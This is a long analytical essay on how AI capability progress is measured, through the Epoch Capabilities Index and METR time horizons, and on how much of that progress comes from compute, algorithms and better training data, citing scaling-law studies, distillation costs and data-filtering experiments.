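The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes that connection through models that have scores on several benchmarks. If GPT-4 has scores on both an old benchmark and a newer one, those scores help place the two on a common scale, even if no other model has scores on both. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the index, with ECI scores for 264 models.

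The method comes from educational testing, where students may take different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, or ECI; *D* is the benchmark's difficulty; and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which is unrelated to the exponent in the loss formula. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the benchmark results, without data on compute or release dates. It then sets the scale, which has no maximum, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

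Two benchmarks of equal difficulty show why a common scale helps. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow one. For the next 10 points of ECI, the formula predicts a gain of about 23 points on ARC-AGI, half the previous gain, and about 17 on WeirdML. Someone looking only at ARC-AGI would see a sharp slowdown, even though ECI rose by the same amount both times.

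Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain on the ECI should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. ECI scores can also shift when Epoch AI adds new results, and they may be too high for models whose developers targeted the benchmarks in training.

Using a single number also means assuming that different tests measure much the same thing. Epoch AI found some support for this in a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, which means they tend to put models in a similar order. But the rankings could agree simply because larger models do better on everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the common factors researchers extract from benchmark scores often stand in for model size.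 Kearns studied other indexes, but the finding is a reason to check that a rise in any such index corresponds to abilities people want.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in more familiar units. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model works on it.

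For each model, METR fits another S-shaped curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. (This *β* is also separate from the one in the loss formula.) The 80% horizon, at which the model should succeed four times out of five, comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

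These two horizons can give very different impressions of progress. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's results for GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later. The 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 to 12.0 hours, but the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. The newer model therefore seems far ahead to someone who can easily check and retry the work, but hardly any better to someone who needs reliable results.

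Part of that contrast comes from the curve fitted to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, which raised its predicted success rate on long tasks.

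The choice of tasks matters even more. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the best models fail few of them. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 61 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

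METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do an employee's daily job, which depends on knowing the project and dealing with other people, and often has no clear measure of success.

Despite these problems, time horizons and ECI both suggest that progress has sped up. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7, and finds that ECI's growth rate also roughly doubled in early 2024. This agreement makes it less likely that the acceleration is just a quirk of METR's tasks. But the two scales describe progress very differently. When Epoch AI launched ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth on the index meant exponential growth in task length.

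### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It had to use mostly different benchmarks for each step, because models had saturated most of the benchmarks where GPT-3 had a meaningful score. The gains were dramatic both times. But Epoch AI chose benchmarks because they were prominent in each period and the earlier model had struggled with them, which makes large gains likely in any period. The comparison is good evidence against the idea that GPT-5 was barely better than GPT-4, but it can't establish which step was larger.

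Time horizons put GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale. Epoch AI reports a 36-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so Epoch AI's ratios imply about 5.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 9 seconds for GPT-3.

| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in 50% time horizon | 36-fold | 25-fold |
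| Months between releases | 33 | 29 |
| Months per doubling | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Added task length | about 5 minutes | about 2 hours 11 minutes |

Three correct ways of measuring progress across the same three models give different results. The gain from the second model to the third was a little smaller than the gain from the first to the second when measured per generation, about the same per month, and 25 times as large in added task length.

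None of these figures gives the return to compute. GPT-5's training compute is unknown, so only the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 allows even a rough calculation. That step brought a 36-fold gain from about 70 times the compute, which extrapolates to a 340-fold gain from a thousandfold increase. Uncertainty about GPT-4's compute widens the estimate to a range of about 140-fold to 1,800-fold, and the whole range still attributes to compute the gains from everything else that improved between the two models.

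A calculation from loss gives a very different answer. Suppose that reducible loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05, and that an agent's chance of a fatal mistake at each step falls in proportion to that loss. A thousandfold increase in compute would then make the agent's time horizon only 1.4 times as long. For compute alone to produce a gain near 340-fold, the rate of fatal mistakes would have to fall far faster than the loss.

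## Separating compute from software progress over time

The 36-fold gain in time horizon from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from both more compute and better methods, and no measure of capability can separate their effects. Software progress is a confounder because it rises along with compute and also makes models more capable, so part of its effect can be mistaken for an effect of compute.

### How large the error can be

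Suppose training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and software progress makes training three times as efficient each year. Compute takes 4.7 years to grow a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude. Over those years software contributes a factor of about 180, or 2.3 orders of magnitude, so effective compute rises by 5.3 orders of magnitude. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, effective compute rises by 7.7 orders of magnitude.

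Someone who plots capability against physical compute alone will put all of that gain down to the three orders of magnitude on the graph.

| Software progress per year | Rise in effective compute while physical compute grows a thousandfold | How much the graph overstates the effect of compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 orders of magnitude | Not at all |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.75 times |
| 10-fold | 7.7 | 2.6 times |

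The inflated slope gives a good forecast only if compute and software keep growing at the same relative pace. If compute growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year while software still improved threefold a year, a thousandfold increase in compute would take 7.5 years and bring 6.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, more than the old slope implies. A developer that scaled up today's recipe a thousandfold at once would gain only 3 orders of magnitude.

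A regression on both compute and release date cannot separate their effects if compute grew at exactly the same rate every year, because the two variables would then carry the same information. Suppose scores rise by 9 points a year. Compute could be responsible for all of that rise, which would mean 14 points per tenfold increase in compute and 43 per thousandfold increase. It could also be responsible for half of the rise or none of it, and all three explanations would fit the data equally well.

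Real models don't lie exactly on the trend, so a regression can separate the effects of compute and date, but only imprecisely. If the correlation between date and the logarithm of compute is *r*, the standard error of compute's estimated effect is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. That is 3.2 times at a correlation of 0.95 and 7.1 times at 0.99. Models far from the trend are the most informative. Many small models use recent methods, but nobody has used 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with the methods of 2018.

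### Putting the date into the scaling law

The best-known attempt to split the two is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token of data become more useful over time:

L = E + A / (N·e^(g·t))^α + B / (D·e^(h·t))^β

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *g* and *h* are the yearly rates at which models get better at using parameters and data, respectively. Compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so software progress raises effective compute at a rate of *g* + *h* and doubles it every ln 2 ÷ (*g* + *h*) years.

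The team fitted about 90 versions of this equation to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and compared how well each version predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, software progress doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is about 2.7-fold growth a year. At that rate, software progress would have multiplied effective compute by 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. A separate calculation attributed 60–95% of the performance gains to compute, based on each factor's average contribution across the different orders in which the factors could be added.

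The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, since no two models in the data show a gain that large. Ho and colleagues also pointed out that bigger models and better algorithms had arrived together, which made their contributions hard to separate. Some versions of the equation let the exponents change over time, so that software progress made the curve steeper instead of just shifting it. These did almost as well as the preferred version, so the data could not show which kind of progress had taken place.

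### Taking the slope from models with the same recipe

A later study avoids part of the problem by comparing models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on an earlier scale where GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They assumed that

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

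where *k* is the return to compute and *b* is the quality of the recipe. They estimated *k* separately within three families of Meta's models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1) and took the average, 0.168. With *k* fixed, they could work out *b* for every other model with a compute estimate. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Fitting *k* to all models at once would have made it too high, because the newer models with more compute also had better recipes.

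With *k* at 0.168, a thousandfold increase in compute gives a gain of 0.168 × ln 1000, or 1.16 units, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Estimates from individual families range from 0.83 to 1.38 units. On the same scale, frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Compute growing 4.3-fold a year would account for 0.25 units of that, a little under half.

These estimates rest on four models per family. The largest LLaMA 2 model has only ten times as many parameters as the smallest, so forecasting a thousandfold increase extends the line far beyond the data. Small differences in *k* also greatly change the estimate of software progress. The LLaMA 2 slope implies 4-fold progress a year, while the lower LLaMA 3.1 slope implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different. When statistical error is also included, their estimates range from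 no progress to 50-fold a year.

### Lines on a graph

Anson Ho, a lead author of both studies, calls a simpler method "lines on a graph". A researcher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute over time, and measures how fast the required compute fell. This method doesn't require assuming how capability depends on compute.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimated the rate of software progress using Epoch AI's compute estimates and Artificial Analysis' index. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line for each capability level and combines the slopes. The weighted average is a 60-fold improvement each year, and the median is 16-fold. With only a handful of models on each line, one level produced a figure of 30,000-fold. The paper's overall guess, which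 also draws on other research, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

The word "catch-up" in that title matters because the lines show how quickly developers learn to use less compute to reproduce what a larger model could already do, sometimes by distilling that model. A distilled model can lower the line dramatically, but its total leaves out the compute used for the larger model. Developers at the frontier have no better model to copy, so their software progress may be much slower.

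### Labs that choose their own compute

Both of Ho's studies estimate one rate of software progress for the whole field, although some developers have better algorithms and data than others at any given time. These differences can bias the estimate, rather than just add noise, if better developers use more or less compute than the rest. That could happen because developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) works out how this affects the 2024 study's estimate.

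If developers with better methods also train on more data, the regression attributes some of their skill to scale, so it overestimates the return to scale and underestimates the rate of software progress. The regression could instead underestimate the return to scale, because a developer with excellent methods might have the best product after a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one, while a weaker rival spends heavily to keep up.

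Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates, with data efficiency truly improving by 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between a developer's methods and its dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

Whitfill checked the direction of the bias by comparing the exponent on data in the 2024 study, about 0.04, with the 0.37 found in experiments that kept the algorithms fixed. The rate of software progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so the estimate could be about nine times too high. Because growth compounds, dividing the rate by nine would reduce the estimate from 2.7-fold growth a year to 12% growth a year.

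That correction is probably too large, and Whitfill offers it only as a first pass. The 2024 study mostly left the floor *E* out of its equation. Without a floor, loss falls by a smaller proportion for each increase in data, which lowers the exponent. But omitting the floor also lowers the yearly effect of software by a similar proportion, and the rate of progress depends on the ratio of the two. The team found that including a floor hardly changed its doubling times. The general criticism still applies to nearly every estimate from published models. To address it, Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or using some event that changed developers' compute without affecting their methods.

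### Compute's share in 809 models

A more recent study does allow for differences between developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression is

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

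The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period effects measure progress shared by all developers across three periods of roughly a year each, and the developer effects measure each company's lasting advantage.

Across all the models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Shared progress between the first period and the last had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold a year. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. At the frontier, though, the study attributes most of the performance to compute: 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. It summarizes these figures as compute explaining 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier.

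The figures for GPT-4.5 give good reason to doubt that compute caused 80–90% of frontier progress. The study puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (10^27.6), based on outside estimates of the model's size and data. That is seven times the top of the range estimated from hardware, and four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described as its largest training run.

The slope is just as questionable. It comes from all 809 models, most of which are small, and at least 770 derive from just 211 base models. When Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on major developers' larger models alone, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 for those developers' smaller models.

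From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. How much of this compute explains depends on both choices.

| Training compute of GPT-4.5 | Contribution of compute with the slope for all models | With the slope for major developers' larger models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as in the study | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, within the hardware range | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Compute's contribution therefore ranges from less than half of the gain to more than all of it. In the original calculation, GPT-4.5 did much worse than expected from its compute, leaving an unexplained residual of −1.3. Most of that residual disappears with the lower compute figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

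Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, ending with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4.5. In this version, compute contributed 1.5. The scores they give imply a total gain of 1.8, but their results table lists a total of 2.5 and components that add up to 1.2, so the table must contain an error.

Even with perfect data, the results could be read causally only if a developer's methods did not change along with its compute. The developer effects remove lasting differences between companies, but not improvements a company made as it scaled up. The sample also excludes reasoning models, so it misses some of the largest recent gains from post-training. The study is decent evidence that frontier developers relied heavily on compute up to early 2025, but it does not establish that four-fifths of the progress would have happened without better methods.

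### Improvements that grow with scale

So far, we have assumed that each software improvement is worth a fixed multiple of compute, so an improvement with a compute multiplier of 3 helps as much as tripling compute, whether the model is tiny or huge. Some improvements do behave like this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range and helps at every size. Others are scale-dependent, such as multi-query attention, which saves memory but makes little difference until models are large.

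Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained Transformers and the older LSTMs at a range of sizes on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each type. All the models were tiny, with at most about 29 million parameters. According to Epoch AI, the first version of the paper found that the improvement from LSTMs to modern Transformers had a compute multiplier of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

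The multiplier grows because the two curves have different exponents. In the paper's current version, reducible loss falls as compute to the power of −0.093 for modern Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. To match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The multiplier is the LSTM's compute divided by the Transformer's, so it grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in *C* makes it about 2.4 times as large.

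The first version's curves, extended to 10²³ FLOP, gave a total gain of over 20,000, close to the 22,000 in the 2024 study. But the Transformer experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude for Transformers and at least six for LSTMs. The current version estimates a gain of 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and its exponents imply about 7,400 at 10²³. Shrinking the gap between the exponents by a quarter lowers the 3,360 to 485, and widening it by a quarter raises it to 35,860. Better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

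The size of the total is therefore very uncertain, but it's clear that a few changes mattered much more than the rest. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two scale-dependent changes. One is the switch to Transformers, and the other is the switch from Kaplan's rule for balancing model size and data to Chinchilla's, which was worth a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The other innovations they tested were together worth a factor of 2.6 at any scale. They may have missed some scale-dependence. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies which found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, over ordinary Transformers kept growing with compute.

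When improvements depend on scale, there is no single correct answer to how much of the progress came from compute. Take a developer that goes from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. On the current version's curves, matching the final model with an LSTM would take about 10^25.5 FLOP, so the total gain is worth 9.5 orders of magnitude of LSTM compute. One can divide it up in two ways:

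| Order of the changes | Gain from software | Gain from compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale up the LSTM, then switch to the Transformer | 3.5 orders of magnitude | 6.0 | 63% |
| Switch to the Transformer, then scale it up | 1.2 | 8.3 | 88% |

Both rows describe the same two models. They differ by 2.3 orders of magnitude only because the developer both added compute and improved the software, so the difference can't be attributed to one more than the other. Published shares range from 60% to 95%, and they could differ this much even if the studies agree on the facts.

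*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme example. Suppose capability equals min(A, T) × T, where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. As long as *A* is larger than *T*, capability is T², so a tenfold increase in compute raises capability a hundredfold with no change in the algorithms. Researchers who assume capability is A × T would conclude that software had also improved tenfold.

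Estimates of software progress also depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers if their advantage over those is assumed to be a constant factor of two.

This matters for predicting the effects of a chip shortage. Using the paper's first version, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain in software efficiency between 2017 and 2025, with compute growing as it did, to a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Limits on compute would thus slow progress both directly and by making the same algorithms less valuable.

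### Measuring progress more often

The distortion that scale-dependence causes in an estimate depends on how much compute rises between measurements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Say a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so software appears to have improved 3.3-fold. But when the company tests the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it finds that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match them, so the improvement with compute held fixed was 2.5-fold.

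The gap is modest because compute only tripled. Even for an improvement as scale-dependent as the Transformer, whose multiplier grows with compute as C^0.39, three months of compute growth at 4.3-fold a year would inflate the multiplier by just 15%. A full year would inflate it by 76%, and a thousandfold increase in compute almost 15-fold. A company that updates its baseline every few months measures each improvement's value at roughly the compute scale where it was introduced, so any later growth in that value is counted as a return to compute.

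Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress this way, and concludes that scale-dependence would only slightly slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software while compute hardly grows. Outsiders can't check this without the companies' data. The guess also doesn't apply to the long-run studies, which compare models across a decade of rising compute.

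### The range of estimates

The estimates of pretraining software progress that Anson Ho collected for Epoch AI range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error margins. Ho's own best guess, which also covers post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

| Source | Software progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
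| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5-fold | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues, current version | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6, from the exponents alone |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. MIRI's is about catching up, the 2024 study covers only pretraining, and Gundlach's team left most improvements in data out of its experiments. A more direct comparison points to the lower end. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, and Ho calculates that this gap implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Ho also finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could improve 10-fold a year, since that would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. He thinks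 better data explains much of the difference.

The inferred return to compute depends on the rate of software progress. If each year frontier models improve by 0.55 units on the 2025 study's scale and compute grows 4.3-fold, then the faster software progresses, the less of that improvement is due to compute.

| Software progress per year | Compute's share of frontier progress | Gain from a thousandfold increase with the same recipe, in GPT-4-to-GPT-5 gaps |
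|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 94% | 2.3 |
| 2-fold | 68% | 1.7 |
| 3-fold | 57% | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 39% | 1.0 |
| 50-fold | 27% | 0.7 |
| 300-fold | 20% | 0.5 |

Ho's best guess implies that a thousandfold increase in compute alone would improve capability by about as much as the full gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the 80% interval corresponds to 0.7 to 1.7 times that gap. The slopes within the LLaMA families give 0.8 to 1.3 times the gap. Both calculations assume that capability keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and that software progress is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale. The Transformer experiments contradict the second assumption.

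## Better training data as a rival explanation

Most estimates of software progress combine the effects of better algorithms and better data. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, counts a token of spam the same as a token from a physics textbook. A developer who replaces the spam with textbooks can therefore get higher scores with no extra compute, and an outsider who knows only each model's compute and scores can't tell whether better data or better algorithms raised the scores.

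Developers improve their data partly by filtering out text that teaches a model little. For example, the public dataset DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026). Developers also add new sources, such as books, code, or answers they pay experts to write. They use existing models to make synthetic data, for example by rewriting a messy web page as a textbook chapter. They also aim training at the skills that benchmarks test, by adding exam-style questions or by choosing the mix of sources that scores best in small trials.

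### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, because much of what they call algorithmic progress comes from better data. In Millidge's view, architectures and core training methods hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, while datasets grew and matched the tested tasks much more closely. The biggest algorithmic advance since then, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, also depends heavily on data.

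One of Millidge's examples is Qwen3, a Chinese model family with nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but far better results. Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2's was mostly ordinary web pages. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure old forum posts, but nobody tests models on those.

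Millidge also expects that a model of GPT-4's size trained on data like GPT-3's would have been much worse than GPT-4, even if OpenAI could have collected enough of that data. OpenAI never released such a model, so it is easy to credit compute with a gain that came from data.

Millidge relies on experience in the field and offers no measurements. The Qwen3 example is also ambiguous, because Qwen3's dataset is larger as well as better, and training a model of a given size on more tokens takes more compute. As a fairer test, Millidge suggests training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute.

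### Crossing recipes with datasets

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

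Patel and Han trained combinations of these recipes and datasets from scratch with five amounts of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best model size each time. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They didn't compare losses because any test text would favor models that had trained on similar text. They calculated compute multipliers by finding how little compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the score of the 2019 version.

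| | Data | Model recipe | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier per year | 1.51 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| Compute multiplier, 2019 to 2025 | 12.0 | 3.7 | about 15 |

They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A formula that adds an effect for the recipe to an effect for the dataset explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes noise and any cases where a recipe works unusually well with particular data.

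Crossing the two factors works because it includes models that no developer would release, such as one with GPT-2's recipe and 2025 data. Suppose four models with equal compute get these (invented) scores:

| | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 40 | 54 |
| 2025 recipe | 45 | 60 |

Someone comparing generations sees only the scores of 40 and 60, and can't tell how much of the 20-point gain came from the data and how much from the recipe. The other two models show that new data adds 14 or 15 points and a new recipe adds 5 or 6. All four models used the same amount of compute, so none of the gain can come from it.

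Measured in compute, the actual gains from data and recipes overlap, even though the scores roughly add. If the gains were independent, changing both would be worth 12.0 × 3.7, or 44 times the compute, but Patel and Han measured only about 15. If they measured each separate multiplier with the other factor in its 2019 form, changing the data first gives a factor of 12.0 for data and then about 1.25 for the recipe, while changing the recipe first gives 3.7 for the recipe and then about 4 for data. The size of data's lead therefore depends on which change comes first.

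It is also doubtful how far the result applies to frontier models, since GPT-4 used about two million times as much compute as the largest runs in the experiment. Many improvements in training recipes keep very large runs stable or make models cheaper to run, and small experiments show little or none of these benefits. Patel and Han themselves think the main contribution of model research was to make larger runs possible.

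The scores are also noisy. Each of the 49 combinations was run only once, while each point on the scaling curves averages at least three runs with different random seeds. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, an early open model, beat GPT-2's at four of the five compute levels but lost at the largest. The scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes patents, court opinions and code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because OLMES tests little of what the Pile adds.

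The experiment may also understate the importance of data, since it left out synthetic text and material written by experts. But the gains it measured may shrink as models grow. Junk data takes up capacity that a small model needs, while a large model may have enough capacity to learn whatever is useful in the junk despite the rest.

### Filters that stop helping

Mohri and colleagues found direct evidence of such shrinking. They compared a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. But models with at least 330 million parameters did better on it than on any filtered version if they were trained long enough.

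They repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to a pool of 240 trillion. They project that the unfiltered pool would overtake a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. A thousand times GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 50 times less, so filtering should still help at that scale. But the projection covers many orders of magnitude, and very strict filters may stop helping much sooner. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the best tier of data got worse beyond about 10²¹ FLOP, apparently because they had used up the good text and were overfitting to it.

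### Shifting the curve or changing its slope

Better data, like better algorithms, can shift the scaling curve or change its exponent. A shift has the same effect as multiplying compute by a constant factor at every scale, but if the exponent changes, that factor varies with scale.

In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) built QualityPajama, a collection of 23 datasets derived from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering and 9 by having a language model rewrite the text. They trained over 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters and fitted a separate scaling law to each dataset. The choice of dataset changed the exponents as well as the coefficients. The curves often crossed, so the best dataset for a small model was not always the best for a large one.

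For five of the filtered datasets, the fitted exponents on compute range from 0.10 to 0.13. A thousandfold increase in compute removes 50% of the reducible loss with the lowest exponent and 59% with the highest. If a strict filter cut a model's reducible loss by 20% today but lowered the exponent from 0.13 to 0.10, the filter's advantage would disappear after a 1,700-fold increase in compute.

If GPT-4's better data only shifted the curve of performance against compute, a forecaster who knew the size of the shift could subtract it and extrapolate from the rest. If the data changed the slope, the return to compute measured in past generations applies only to the data those models were trained on, and the forecaster would need the slope for a dataset that nobody has assembled yet.

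The evidence for different slopes is weaker than you would expect from the number of models. One of the fitted floors is 0.05 nats per token, which would mean text is almost perfectly predictable. A floor that is too low usually makes the exponent too low. The fitted coefficients and exponents also rose and fell together, a common sign that a fit can't separate them well. The crossings that Mohri and colleagues observed directly are better evidence that a dataset's advantage can depend on scale.

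The same caution applies to the study's most striking gain. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text and, according to the fitted curves, made training 100 times as efficient. But the filtering experiments used at most about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per model, and the curves extend far beyond that.

### Compute hidden in a teacher

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher), which provides written answers or probabilities for each possible next token. The student looks efficient partly because its compute total normally leaves out the teacher's compute.

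Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the full cost. In simplified form it is

total compute ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

where *N_S* and *N_T* are the parameters of the student and teacher, *D_S* is the number of tokens the student trains on, and *D_T* is the number the teacher trained on. The three terms are the cost of training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher.

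Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, and its student has 8 billion parameters and trains on 1 trillion.

| What the total includes | FLOP | Multiple of the student's own training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10²² | 1 |
| And running the teacher | 8.5 × 10²³ | 18 |
| And training the teacher | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 770 |

If the student matches an older model that took 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the comparison appears to show a tenfold gain from better software. Counting the teacher's compute, the student took over 70 times as much as the older model. Neither figure is fully right, because a developer may use the teacher for many students and also sell access to it.

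Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When they included the compute used to train the teacher, distilling a single student always gave a worse result than using the same total compute for ordinary training. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and even then ordinary training caught up given enough compute.

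Users benefit from the student model's gains, but those gains are a poor guide to the results of a training run a thousand times larger, because that run would have no larger model to learn from.

### Training on the tested task

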